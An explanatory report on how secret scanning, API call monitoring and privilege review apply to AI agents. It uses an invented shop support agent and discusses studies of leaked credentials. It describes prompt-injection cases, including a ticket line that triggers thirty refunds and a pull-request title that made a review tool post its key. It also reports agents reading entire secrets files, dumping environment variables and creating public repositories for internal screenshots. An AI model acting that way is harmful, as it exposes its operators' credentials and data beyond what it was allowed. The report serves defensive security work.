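# Secret scanning, API call monitoring and privilege review for AI agents in production

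## What are secret scanning, API call monitoring and privilege review, and why do agents need them?

Secret scanning, API call monitoring and privilege review are three security practices for software that holds credentials and acts on other systems. Secret scanning automatically searches code, files, logs and messages for exposed passwords and keys. API call monitoring records the requests a program sends to other systems and looks for any that do not fit its usual pattern. Privilege review checks what a program may access, what it uses and what it still needs, then removes the access it does not need. Security teams used all three before AI agents existed. Agents hold the same sort of credentials as older programs, but it is harder to predict how they will use them.

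### The basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Given a goal, the model generates a tool call, receives the result and repeats this until the task ends. Unlike a chatbot that can only explain how to return a pair of shoes, an agent can also book the courier. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), uses the same definition, but the centre now writes "SI agents", for super intelligence.

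A secret is a private value that grants access, such as a password, API key, token or private key. "Credential" means the same thing here. Many of the secrets that software uses work for anyone who has them. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that this is true of API keys and bearer tokens, because neither proves who is presenting it. Some newer techniques tie a token to the program that received it, which makes a stolen copy much less useful.

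A tool call is a model's request to run a function. The model cannot fetch anything by itself. When someone asks a voice assistant about tomorrow's weather, the model writes the names of a forecast function and a city, and the program around the model runs the function.

An API call is a request that one program sends to another through the receiving program's application programming interface (API), the set of requests it accepts. A weather app makes an API call each time it fetches a forecast. One tool call often leads to several API calls.

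A non-human identity is an account, key or token that belongs to software rather than a person, such as the account an office backup program uses to copy files every night. A permission is the right to do one kind of action on one kind of resource. For example, reading a colleague's calendar and changing it require separate permissions. A token's scope is the set of permissions it has.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Its documentation compares it to a USB-C port. The maker of a calendar app builds one MCP server, and any agent that supports the standard can connect to it. Tools in the Model Context Protocol (2024) are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them based on the user's prompt and its own understanding of the context. The fifth release of the specification came out on 28 July 2026,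 according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Authorization is optional in the standard. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of that release that covers access, remote servers that require authorization accept tokens with scopes, and the agent's side must send the token with every request. Servers that run on the same machine and communicate directly with the agent take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts.

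### A support agent and its credentials

From here on, we use the example of an invented online shop with a customer-support agent that reads tickets, looks up orders and issues refunds through the shop's APIs. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the ticket, finds the order, sees that the customer bought the kettle nine days ago, refunds 45 euros and posts a reply. It needs four credentials to do this.

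| Credential | What it opens | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | The API of the company that supplies the language model | An environment variable on the server that runs the agent |
| Helpdesk token | Tickets, replies and internal notes, through a remote MCP server | The agent program's memory; a longer-lived token that fetches new ones sits in a secrets manager |
| Order key | The shop's order system | A plain-text configuration file, left over from a pilot project |
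| Payment key | Refunds of up to 100 euros each | A secrets manager, which is a vault program that hands out credentials on request |

The order key is the obvious weak spot. NIST lists configuration files, markdown files and logs among the widely accessible places where credentials are often stored unprotected.

In a careful design, these values never enter the language model's context (the text that the model works from). The model outputs a call for an order lookup, and the program around it adds the order key when it sends the request. But this separation is easy to break. If the agent has a tool that reads files, it can open the configuration file. If the order system returns an error message that repeats the whole failed request, the key enters the context too, and the model can then include it in anything it writes.

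### What each practice watches

Secret scanning searches the text an agent writes for secrets such as keys. *Guide to secret scanning* (Robertson and Kosinski, 2026), published by IBM, which sells such tools, lists code repositories, build systems, logs and workplace tools such as Slack and Jira as places to scan. For the support agent, the places would be its replies, internal notes and logs. Suppose the order system fails and returns an error message containing the order key. The agent pastes the message into an internal note so that a colleague can investigate, and everyone with a helpdesk login can now read the key. Only a search of the note's text would find it. API call monitoring would not flag the note, because posting one is a normal call for this agent, and a privilege review would find that the agent is entitled to post notes.

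API call monitoring tracks what the agent does. Suppose a customer adds a line to a ticket saying that shop policy has changed and all past orders on the account now qualify for a refund. The agent treats the line as an instruction and sends thirty refunds in four minutes, each under 100 euros. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model will read. Secret scanning would find nothing, because the text contains no secret. A privilege review would leave the refund permission in place, because the agent needs it to do its job. Monitoring can reveal the attack because thirty refunds is far above the agent's baseline (a statistical description of its normal behaviour) of roughly one refund per ticket. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with the cyber security agencies of the United States,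 Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends such baselines, with alerts or automatic pauses when an agent departs from them.

Privilege review checks what the agent is allowed to do. Whoever set up the pilot copied the order key's permissions from an older integration, so the key can also read every customer's record and delete orders. The agent has done neither. A scanner has no leaked text to find and a monitor has no odd call to flag, and that may stay true for years. Someone can find the extra permissions only by comparing what the key allows with what the agent does.

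Borah (2026), in *Governing AI Agent Identities*, describes how such a surplus could expose customer data. A support ticket contains an instruction to look up a different customer's details and include them in the reply, and the agent complies because its token covers the entire customer table. Borah argues that if the token had covered only a single lookup, the same attack would have disclosed nothing and left an anomaly in a log. He works for Akto, a company that sells security for AI agents, but his argument does not rely on the company's figures. He adds that moving a key into a secrets manager changes how the key is stored but not what it gives access to. If the shop moved its order key into one, the agent could still read every customer's record.

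Permissions can also pile up without anyone making a mistake. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), when an agent's token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. Software acting for a user should then request a new token that combines the old scopes with the new one, so that the agent keeps the permissions it needs for other operations. This process only adds permissions, so someone has to remove them later.

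### How an agent differs from an ordinary service account

A service account is a non-human identity for a program with a fixed job. The shop could have used one to handle refunds. A customer would fill in a form, and a script would check the purchase date and call the payment company's API. A developer would have written every call the script can make and could list them all.

Nobody can write that list for the support agent, because the agent chooses its own steps for each ticket. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents may act differently even on prompts that appear identical, and NIST warns that agents can probe several paths to a goal, use unexpected tools or data, and pick up orphaned credentials. This makes it hard to say what the smallest sufficient set of permissions is. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish "least privilege" for an agent whose required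 actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. This unpredictability also makes baselines looser, since a new sequence of calls may be a sensible response to an unusual ticket.

The agent also reads untrusted text. The refund script stores a customer's message in a database field, and nothing in the message can change what the script does next. A language model receives instructions and data as text in the same context, and anyone who can open a ticket can add text to that context. A customer who has no right to issue refunds can therefore get the agent to issue them, which security engineers call a "confused deputy" problem.

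An AI support agent mostly copies text between systems, such as from a ticket into a reply, from an error message into a note, or from order details into a log. Unlike a script, which copies only the fields its developer named, the agent copies whatever seems relevant, so a key stored in one file can end up in three other systems the same day.

Finally, an agent can do harm through valid credentials without producing an error. An MCP server that checks authorization returns error 401 when a token is missing or invalid, and 403 when the token lacks the necessary permission. It reports the thirtieth refund as a success because the token is genuine and its scope covers refunds. An alarm that goes off only on failed logins and refused requests would miss it. In *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems*, Vakulov (2026) identifies the central difficulty as the fact that an agent's actions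 can look legitimate in the logs and at the API level and still amount to a breach. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of a procurement agent whose trusted identity produces audit logs that look proper, which delays detection.

The NIST paper says that many of the faults it describes, such as shared credentials, long-lived keys and overly broad access, have been problems in identity management for decades. Borah argues that agents break the assumptions behind the older controls. Both seem right, because the faults are old but an agent makes them more likely to matter. If the refund script held the over-broad order key, the key's extra permissions would go unused unless an attacker stole the key or took over the script, because none of the script's code uses them. The support agent might use those permissions while handling an ordinary ticket, simply because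 of how a customer worded a request.

### Measuring mistakes

Scanners and monitors both classify items as suspicious or harmless, and they sometimes make mistakes. Suppose the support agent writes 1,000 messages in a week, and 10 of them contain a real secret. The scanner flags 20 messages, of which 8 contain a secret and 12 do not.

- Recall is the share of real cases that the scanner catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
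- Precision is the share of alerts that are real: 8 of 20, or 40%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the scanner flags: 12 of 990, or about 1.2%.

More than half of the alerts are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 1.2%. If the agent writes 10,000 messages and still only 10 contain a secret, the same scanner finds 8 of them and raises about 121 false alarms. Precision drops to roughly 6% because secrets are rarer among the messages. A vendor's false-positive rate is therefore of little use for estimating the workload unless one also knows how common real secrets are. Robertson and Kosinski call false positives a particular problem for secret scanning, since tools that look for random-seeming strings also flag test data and encrypted hashes.

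Recall is harder to measure in production because nobody has a list of the secrets the scanner missed. Testers usually plant known secrets and count how many the scanner finds, so the result depends on how closely the planted secrets resemble real ones.

### Blocking an action and noticing it

Prevention stops an action before it takes effect, while detection identifies it as it happens or afterwards. The payment key's limit of 100 euros is prevention. It would stop a refund of 5,000 euros but not thirty small ones. An alert on the number of refunds is detection, and the money may have left by the time an employee reads the alert. Agents make this delay more harmful because, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, they can work faster than people can monitor them.

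The same tool can often either detect a problem or prevent it. A secret scanner can hold a reply until it has checked the text, or it can search the day's logs overnight. An API call monitor can send an alert or pause the agent. A privilege review detects access the agent doesn't need, and removing that access prevents its later use. Just-in-time access, which grants a permission for one task and withdraws it afterwards, is meant to leave less surplus access to find.

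In practice, detection and blocking differ in the consequences of a false positive. A false alert takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, while a false block keeps the customer with the broken kettle waiting for her 45 euros. This is a reason to block where alerts are nearly always right or the harm couldn't be undone, and to rely on detection elsewhere.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends asking a human to approve actions that have high impact or are hard to reverse. Asking for approval of every action risks the consent fatigue that NIST warns about, in which people who face a constant stream of requests learn to click "allow" without reading. If an employee had to approve every refund at the shop, the thirty bad ones would probably arrive in the same queue as a few hundred good ones.

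## Where do agents leak credentials, and how often?

An agent can leak a key into any place it writes to, and it writes to more places than older software does. A conventional application keeps a secret inside a secrets manager and a few trusted processes. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists the places an agent adds, including a persistent conversation, execution traces, messages between agents and output that users see. Researchers have counted leaks in several of these places, but their percentages aren't directly comparable, because some count keys on the open internet and others count keys that entered a model's context and perhaps went no further.

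### One key's path through a run

Suppose the online shop wants its support agent to tell customers their delivery dates. A developer asks a coding agent, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on her laptop, to add this feature. The order key is still in the plain-text configuration file from the pilot project. The coding agent opens that file to see what the order system returns, and the key enters the model's context. If the model runs on its supplier's servers, the program around the model sends the context there with each request, so the supplier receives the key too.

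The agent then writes a test script and hardcodes the key instead of having the script read it from the environment at runtime. It commits the script to Git and pushes it to GitHub. Deleting the key from the script later won't help much, because Git keeps the earlier version.

The support agent needs to reach the new function, so the coding agent also sets up a small MCP server on the same machine. Developers commonly put the credentials for such a server in a configuration file, next to the command that starts it. The project folder now contains another copy of the order key, which the next commit may include.

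When an agent runs a test that prints the full request for debugging, the output includes the key. That output returns to the model's context, and a copy goes into the logs. Many coding agents also save the session as a transcript and keep memory files, which are notes to load in later sessions. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* (2026), the security company Apiiro found secrets in transcripts, memory files and handoff notes that developers had put on GitHub, though it mainly studied saved command approvals.

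An agent can also leak credentials at the last step, when it reports on its work. Its comment on a pull request may quote a failed request that contains a key, and its screenshot may show a settings page with the key on it. An attacker can also cause such a leak deliberately. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan got a Claude Code review tool to post its own API key as a comment by typing an instruction into a pull request's title.

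The damage depends on who can read the key in each place.

| Where the key ends up | Who can read it there |
|---|---|
| Generated code and commits | Everyone with access to the project, including its history; on public GitHub, anyone |
| MCP configuration file | The same people, and any program on the machine that can read the folder |
| Tool output in the model's context | The model's supplier, and anyone whose text can steer the rest of the session |
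| Logs and traces | Operations staff and the company that hosts the logs |
| Transcripts and memory files | Later sessions of the agent, and anyone who copies the folder |
| Tickets, chats and comments | Everyone in the channel or on the ticket |
| Screenshots | Anyone who can open the image |

### Keys in public code

The largest count of leaked secrets is GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which covers the 1.94 billion public commits on GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, so it benefits from reporting a large number. Its software counts every match for keys with a recognisable format, such as a fixed prefix. For passwords and other secrets without a recognisable format, a machine-learning model first filters out false positives. GitGuardian reports that this filter has a precision of 99% or more, but the figure comes from an internal evaluation. The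 company excludes projects with abnormally high leak rates, and it rescanned the years back to 2021 with the same software to make the yearly counts comparable.

By this count, developers added 28.65 million new secrets to public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Commits grew faster, by 43%. Dividing secrets by commits gives just under 15 secrets per 1,000 commits in 2025, down from nearly 16 the year before, so the record total came from the growth in commits rather than a higher rate of leaks.

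Commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can include a line in the commit message that names Claude as co-author. GitGuardian used this line to identify the agent's work and found that 3.2% of those commits leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

The monthly rate for tagged commits climbed to 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August 2025, about 2.4 times the human rate, then dropped to 13 per 1,000 by December, about the same as the human rate. GitGuardian notes that the drop coincides with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and suggests that either the model or the way people worked with it had improved. But if the rate peaked in August and declined steadily from there, the drop began before the model came out.

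GitGuardian's yearly and monthly figures are also inconsistent, and it doesn't explain why. The yearly average of 3.2% is 32 per 1,000, which is higher than the worst month. Rounding can't account for this, because December had 2.16 million tagged commits, more than a quarter of the year's total, at only 13 per 1,000. The other eleven months would have to average almost 40 per 1,000. Perhaps the two series use different filters. The month-to-month changes are probably more reliable than the yearly average.

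Even the August peak may be a poor measure of how carefully the model handles keys. From April onward, Claude Code commits had about twice as many lines as others, and so roughly twice as many chances to include a key. Size alone could therefore explain most of the gap in leak rates. GitGuardian doesn't give a leak rate per line, which would settle the question. It is also inconsistent about whether the size difference lasted, writing both that commit sizes had evened out by the end of the year and that AI-assisted commits remain consistently larger. If the sizes did even out, they did so as the leak rates converged, as one would expect if size was the cause.

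Inexperience is another possible cause. According to GitGuardian's web page for the report, 54% of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. If beginners used Claude Code more and leaked more keys, the tag would partly measure inexperience. The published figures don't separate the effect of inexperience from the effect of using Claude Code.

The tag misses some AI-written code, because a developer can delete the line and code pasted from a chatbot never had one. GitGuardian's "human-only" comparison group must therefore contain a good deal of code that a model wrote, which blurs the difference between the groups. This doesn't explain why the rates converged, though, because the "human-only" rate was about 13 per 1,000 in both August (31 divided by 2.4) and December, while the rate for tagged commits fell.

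The December figure seems more useful for a company deciding whether to let coding agents commit code, and it gives no reason to think that an agent's commit is more likely to leak a key than a colleague's. But tagged commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, and at 13 per 1,000, the December commits would still contain about 28,000 secrets. The series ends in December, so it doesn't cover how 2026 models behave.

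Outsiders can count leaks only in public code, but private code often contains secrets too. GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories (project folders under version control) that it monitors, against 5.6% of public ones. It also found that 28% of internal incidents came only from tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, and that 4% of secrets turned up both there and in code. People pasted many of these keys into a chat to fix something in a hurry, and GitGuardian doesn't say how many came from agents. But an agent that posts to tickets and channels adds text to the same places, as the shop's support agent did when it pasted an error message into an internal note.

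### MCP files and developers' machines

GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. Its automatic checks confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. Others probably worked too, but GitGuardian can only check secrets for services it has built a check for, which excludes custom systems such as a small shop's own order system.

GitGuardian puts much of the blame on setup guides. Popular quickstarts for MCP servers put the API key in the configuration file, either as an argument in the command that starts the server or as a separate value. Examples for PostgreSQL databases include a complete connection string with a username and password. A person or coding agent that copies the example and commits the folder publishes the key. Among the secrets that worked, 19.2% were Google API keys and 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings, which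 can give access to a whole database.

A key stored only on a laptop is also at risk. In November 2025, a second wave of the Shai-Hulud attack spread through npm packages, which are ready-made components for JavaScript programs. When someone installed an infected package, its code searched the machine for secrets and posted them to GitHub. GitGuardian analysed the data collected from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, build output and the caches of development tools.

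GitGuardian gives the share of these machines that held more than ten secrets as about 30% in its PDF and 44% on its web page. The 44% figure is right, because the underlying histogram on the web page shows 3,074 of the 6,943 machines above ten. The lower figure happens to match the share with more than twenty.

No agent leaked these secrets. The machines were not a random sample, since all of them had installed an infected package, and 59% were servers that build and test code automatically rather than people's laptops. But the data show how many secrets a program with access to the files on such a machine, such as a coding agent, could read. GitGuardian thinks the true number is higher because the attack didn't search the folders where agents keep their memory.

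### How printed output becomes a leak

Developers often print values to check that their code works. This is harmless in most programs because the output appears on the developer's own screen. When an agent runs the same code, the output goes somewhere else.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied this in agent skills. A skill is a package that equips an agent for a task, usually a file of written instructions with some scripts. One skill for Google's office programs printed the access token and refresh token that it received at login. The leak works like this:

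1. The developer adds a line that prints the tokens, to check that the login succeeds, and publishes the skill with that line still in it.
2. A user installs the skill, and the user's agent runs the script.
3. The script writes the tokens to standard output, the stream of text that would normally appear in a terminal window.
4. The program around the model captures that stream, because this is how the model gets the result of a tool call, and adds all of it to the context.
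5. From then on the tokens go wherever the context goes. The model can repeat them in a reply or a file, and a user who asks to see the tokens in the output can get them. A hidden instruction in a web page that the agent reads later in the session can ask for them too.

The agent's software is designed to pass on output that the developer assumed only she would see, so credentials in that output can leak without a break-in.

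Chen and colleagues confirmed credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 skills, or 3.1%, in a random 10% sample of SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They searched the skills' instructions and code for signs of credential handling and kept 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated environment containing fake credentials, each with a unique marker so that they could trace it. Each candidate ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hostile instruction planted in the content it processed. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously to confirm which ones leaked credentials.

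Of the 520 skills, 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. The careless skills had 1,371 separate faults, of which 1,007 (73.5%) were cases of information exposure, mostly through debug printing and logging. That percentage is a share of the faults in careless skills and doesn't measure how many skills or agents leak. Another 249 faults were hardcoded credentials, spread over 107 skills. About 72% of the hardcoding cases had commit messages that mentioned an AI coding tool, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that such tools spread bad practices. They don't report how often commit messages for skills without leaks mention one, so the figure is weak evidence for that claim.

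A later and larger study found far fewer printed keys. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) screened all 48,682 skills on another marketplace, ClawHub, using software that traces how data moves through code. They then checked the flagged cases manually and confirmed 22 leaks through printed output, fewer than one per 2,000 skills. In Chen and colleagues' sample, information exposure affected 352 skills, or about one in 50.

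The marketplaces may differ, but the definitions surely matter more. Li and colleagues counted a case only if a genuine secret value reached the output, and threw out variable names, masked previews and host names. On that standard only about 5% of the flagged cases were real. Chen and colleagues' category is wider and takes in other sensitive values as well. More importantly, 237 of their 437 careless skills leaked in at most one of three ordinary runs and earned their label when the content contained a hostile instruction. In a run like that, the agent's obedience may be as much to blame as the skill's code. (This also sits awkwardly with the paper's claim that 466 of the 520 leak during normal execution.)

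Li and colleagues' count of 22 is a lower bound, because they read all the flagged cases that showed signs of a credential close to the print statement but only a sample of the rest. Their figure is still probably nearer the true number of published skills that print a real key. Print statements do leak keys whichever figure is right, so a company that writes its own skills has to check its own print statements. Neither marketplace's figure predicts how many leaks it will find.

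### One token, and the rest of the file

An agent can also load credentials into its context without a faulty skill. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case that NordLayer, a security company, observed with its product AI Scout. A quality assurance engineer had asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for the access token to GitLab, which hosted the code. That file also held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

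The assistant needed only one line of a file containing passwords, but in ten sessions over three weeks it read the whole file, sending the contents to an outside AI service each time. When it later found a fresh copy of the project without the file, it listed all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then wrote that it had leaked secrets into the session's tool output and recommended rotating them.

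This is a single case from a company that sells a remedy, and it shows no sign that an outsider misused the passwords. It is instructive because everyone followed the instructions. The engineer asked for a review, the project file pointed to the token, and the assistant fetched it. The warning came only after three weeks of the same behaviour, and each session started without any knowledge of the earlier ones. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer says engineers often tell assistants to fetch credentials directly. If the GitLab token had been in its own file, the same ten sessions would have exposed only that one credential.

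### Screenshots in public repositories

Agents publish images as well as text. In late September 2026, *PixelLeak*, by the security company Glow, described more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents had posted publicly on GitHub. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations and appeared in more than 900 repositories. Glow doesn't name the organisations, but says they include one of the world's largest technology companies and a leading AI developer.

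Developers had asked their agents to prove that a visual change worked, with pictures from before and after. The leaks happened because GitHub lets a person attach images to a pull request in a web browser, but had no way to do it from the command line, where coding agents work. Images stored in a private repository didn't display for reviewers either, so the agents created a public repository next to the private one and put the pictures there. Glow reproduced this with Claude Code and Opus 5 on a version of Minesweeper. The model's reasoning text correctly described why a private image would appear broken and concluded that hosting the files elsewhere was the only way to meet the request, but it didn't address who else could open them.

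At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the screenshots showed a utility company's billing records. At a financial firm, they showed a treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a skill within a week, and they went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features that were weeks or months from release. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review.

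Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) repeats Glow's finding that in 93% of cases the screenshots were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. A security team that checks only the company's official GitHub account would miss those repositories.

It is less clear whether PixelLeak exposed many credentials. Glow's summary of its page for search engines mentions secrets and live administrator access, but the cases in the text involve customer records, consoles and unreleased features. Glow advises companies to rotate any credentials legible in the images. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), a Japanese account of the case, adds that Glow hasn't published how it found or counted the images, or said whether any outsider downloaded them. It also notes that GitHub added image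 attachments to its command-line program on 1 September, which removes the original reason for the workaround. An agent that has saved the old method as a skill may keep using it.

### Tests of running agents

None of the figures so far measures how often agents leak credentials in production. GitGuardian counted commits, Glow counted images, and Chen, Li and their colleagues counted skills. Three benchmarks come closer because they run agents and check their output, but all three use test tasks.

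*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested groups of agents in which a coordinator hands parts of a task to others. In one example, a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent in a message no customer would see. The benchmark defines seven channels through which data can escape: final output, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, logs and stored files. The large-scale results cover three of them. Over 4,979 runs with five models, private data leaked in 27.2% of final outputs, 68.8% of messages between agents and 46.7% of shared memories.

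By this count, checking only the final output would have missed a leak in 41.7% of all runs, which is a strong argument for scanning the messages agents send each other. The figure is less useful for estimating how often agents leak keys. The data were things like diagnoses and social security numbers, and a field counted as leaked if it appeared where the task didn't require it, even if no outsider could read it. Under this strict rule, forwarding a full case file to another agent counts as a leak. A diagnosis may also look relevant to a model in a way that an API key doesn't. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by now. The tendency to pass on the whole context probably extends to credentials, but there is no reason to expect the same percentage.

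*PRISM* (2026) uses a similar setup designed around real credential formats. Its agents share one context and can search a repository that holds 40 secrets. Each agent's output is added to the shared context, so if one agent writes out a key, every later agent receives it and may leak it again. The benchmark's 2,000 tasks range from nearly innocent questions to open attempts to extract a key. This mix is meant to stress defences, so the leak rates reflect how agents behave under attack rather than in ordinary use.

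*CredLeakBench* (2026) tests whether agents hand credentials to illegitimate destinations such as fake login pages, both when a user tells them to log in somewhere and when they monitor an email inbox on their own. In these leaks, the agent uses the password to log in, as intended, but on the wrong site. Leaks were a consistent problem across seven models, and some happened even though the user had never asked the agent to log in anywhere. Restrictive instructions reduced leaks partly by making the agents less willing to act at all. Having the agents explicitly verify the destination worked better, since it could reduce leaks and also help them finish genuine tasks. But even the agents that avoided a phishing page rarely went on to complete the task through the real site.

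## How does a secret scanner work, and what does it miss?

Most secret scanners apply several tests in order, first to find strings that look like keys or passwords and then to discard the ones that seem harmless. The quick tests run over every line, and the slow ones run only on what is left. This works well for keys in a standard format but much less well for passwords people make up, and the text around agents contains plenty of both.

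### From a pattern to a working key

Many companies begin their keys with a fixed prefix. Access key IDs from Amazon Web Services (AWS) often start with AKIA, followed by 16 capital letters and digits, and GitHub's classic personal access tokens start with ghp_. A scanner searches for each format with a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns, and reports any matches. Chen and colleagues used such prefixes in the first step of their study of agent skills. They also searched for the start of database addresses (postgres://), the first line of a private key file, and general words such as SECRET and TOKEN.

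The online shop's payment key probably has such a prefix, but its order key doesn't, because the shop's developers built the order system and generated the key as a plain random string. A scanner that relies on the standard formats will miss it. The shop could fix this by starting its own keys with a distinctive prefix, such as "shop_order_", and adding a scanner rule that matches it.

A pattern also matches strings that only look like keys, such as an invented key in a tutorial. Some companies therefore include a checksum in each key, a few characters calculated from the rest. In GitHub's classic tokens, the checksum is the last six characters. The scanner recalculates the checksum and drops the match if the result differs. The checksum has 32 bits, so a random string of the right shape would pass about once in 4.3 billion tries. The test needs no network connection, but it can't show whether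 a token still works.

Keys without a known format usually look random, and scanners measure this with Shannon entropy. If each different character makes up a share p of the string, the entropy in bits per character is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the different characters. In a string of 16 different characters, each has p = 1/16. The base-2 logarithm of 1/16 is −4, so each character contributes 0.25 and together they give H = 4. In "summer", the letter m makes up 2/6 of the word and s, u, e and r make up 1/6 each. The m contributes about 0.53 and the others about 0.43 each, for a total of about 2.25. The scanner reports strings above a threshold, often somewhere between 3 and 4.5 bits.

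The formula measures only how often characters repeat and ignores their order, so "abcdefghijklmnop" scores 4 bits, the same as a random key with 16 different characters. A string of n characters can't exceed log₂ n, so an eight-character password never scores above 3 bits, however random it is. A typical human password such as "Kettle2026!" scores about 2.9. A string needs at least 12 different characters to reach a threshold of 3.5 bits, and few people choose passwords like that. Session identifiers, commit hashes and encoded images often score high, and an agent's output contains many of them.

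The surrounding text helps distinguish real secrets from false matches. A random string after "password =" is more suspicious than one after "commit". Chen and colleagues kept a match in a skill's written instructions only if further signs of trouble appeared within three sentences, such as a credential word together with a verb like "send" or "log". In code, they removed comments and placeholders such as "your-api-key-here", then checked whether the program passed the credential to a function that prints, sends or saves it.

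These filters cut the 8,679 skills that contained a keyword to 3,156 candidates. But filtering by context can also discard working keys. A developer who comments out a line containing a working key still publishes the key, and a scanner that skips comments will miss it.

A machine-learning classifier does the same job without hand-written rules. It learns from strings that people have labelled as real secrets or harmless, and takes into account the variable's name, the file type and the nearby code. GitGuardian uses such a classifier to filter its password matches. GitHub offers a password search that uses a language model, and lists the results separately from its ordinary alerts.

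Finally, the scanner can test the key by sending the service a harmless request, such as asking which account the key belongs to. If the service accepts the request, the key works; otherwise, it has probably been cancelled or was never real. TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, can do this for several hundred kinds of credential, but the shop would have to write its own check for its order system. Testing a credential means using it, which is fine for a company checking its own keys but legally doubtful for a researcher who finds a stranger's.

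### Passwords in approved commands

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro published a study of a Claude Code settings file that shows how much these tests can miss. Claude Code asks the developer for permission before it runs most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves an approval rule in the settings file, which is in the project folder. Sometimes the rule is a pattern that covers many similar commands, and sometimes it is the exact command, including any password in it. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Apiiro reproduced the problem with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 and traced it to Claude Code rather than to the models.

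Claude Code configures Git to ignore the file, but only in the developer's personal settings on one machine. If a colleague copies the project to another computer, or someone committed the file earlier, Git publishes it with the rest of the project.

Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that Apiiro examined 104,185 public copies of the file on GitHub between 1 and 3 November. Apiiro found 1,379 different secrets, spread across 1,122 of the copies (1.1%). They included 379 database passwords, 122 high-privilege keys for the database host Supabase, 43 server logins and 23 AWS keys. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were affected, and one had published the owner password of a medical-records database. When Apiiro added older versions of the file, shared settings and saved chat transcripts, the total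 rose to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

Two popular open-source scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, did poorly on the 1,122 files. Apiiro's counts imply that only 300 files set off both.

| Result | Files | Share of 1,122 |
|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks flagged the file | 564 | 50% |
| TruffleHog flagged the file | 643 | 57% |
| At least one flagged it | 907 | 81% |
| Both flagged it | 300 | 27% |
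| Neither flagged it | 215 | 19% |

Apiiro, quoted by Cybernews, explains that scanners look for a company's prefix or a long random string. A password typed after "PGPASSWORD=", which passes it to the PostgreSQL database program, is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". If a developer approves a command containing PGPASSWORD=Kettle2026!, the scanner misses the password because it matches no company's key format and its entropy is too low.

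This gap seems at least partly fixable with existing techniques. A scanner could have a rule that reports whatever follows "PGPASSWORD=", and similar rules for the other common commands that take a password. These rules would need to recognise harmless values, such as a reference to a password stored elsewhere.

TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) puts more weight on the location, and argues that agents have created new places where secrets collect outside the usual checks. *The New .env*, from the security vendor Radware, makes a similar claim about the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of every session. Radware attributes more than 80% of the keys it found in those files to people typing them in. Location matters if nobody scans the folder, but Gitleaks and TruffleHog each missed over 40% of Apiiro's files when they scanned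 them, so scanning the new places won't be enough without better rules.

Apiiro's percentages have some weaknesses. It didn't test whether the credentials worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. Menow's *Claude Code : ce clic pour gagner du temps* explains that Apiiro classed values as secrets by their format and context. Any value it misclassified would count against the scanners, and any secret it overlooked would be missing from the results. Apiiro also counted whole files, so a scanner gets full credit for a file even if it found only one of three secrets in it. The published figures don't include false alerts. Apiiro also has an interest in the result, since its product page, *Secrets Security*, sells a competing tool with the argument that detection alone isn't enough.

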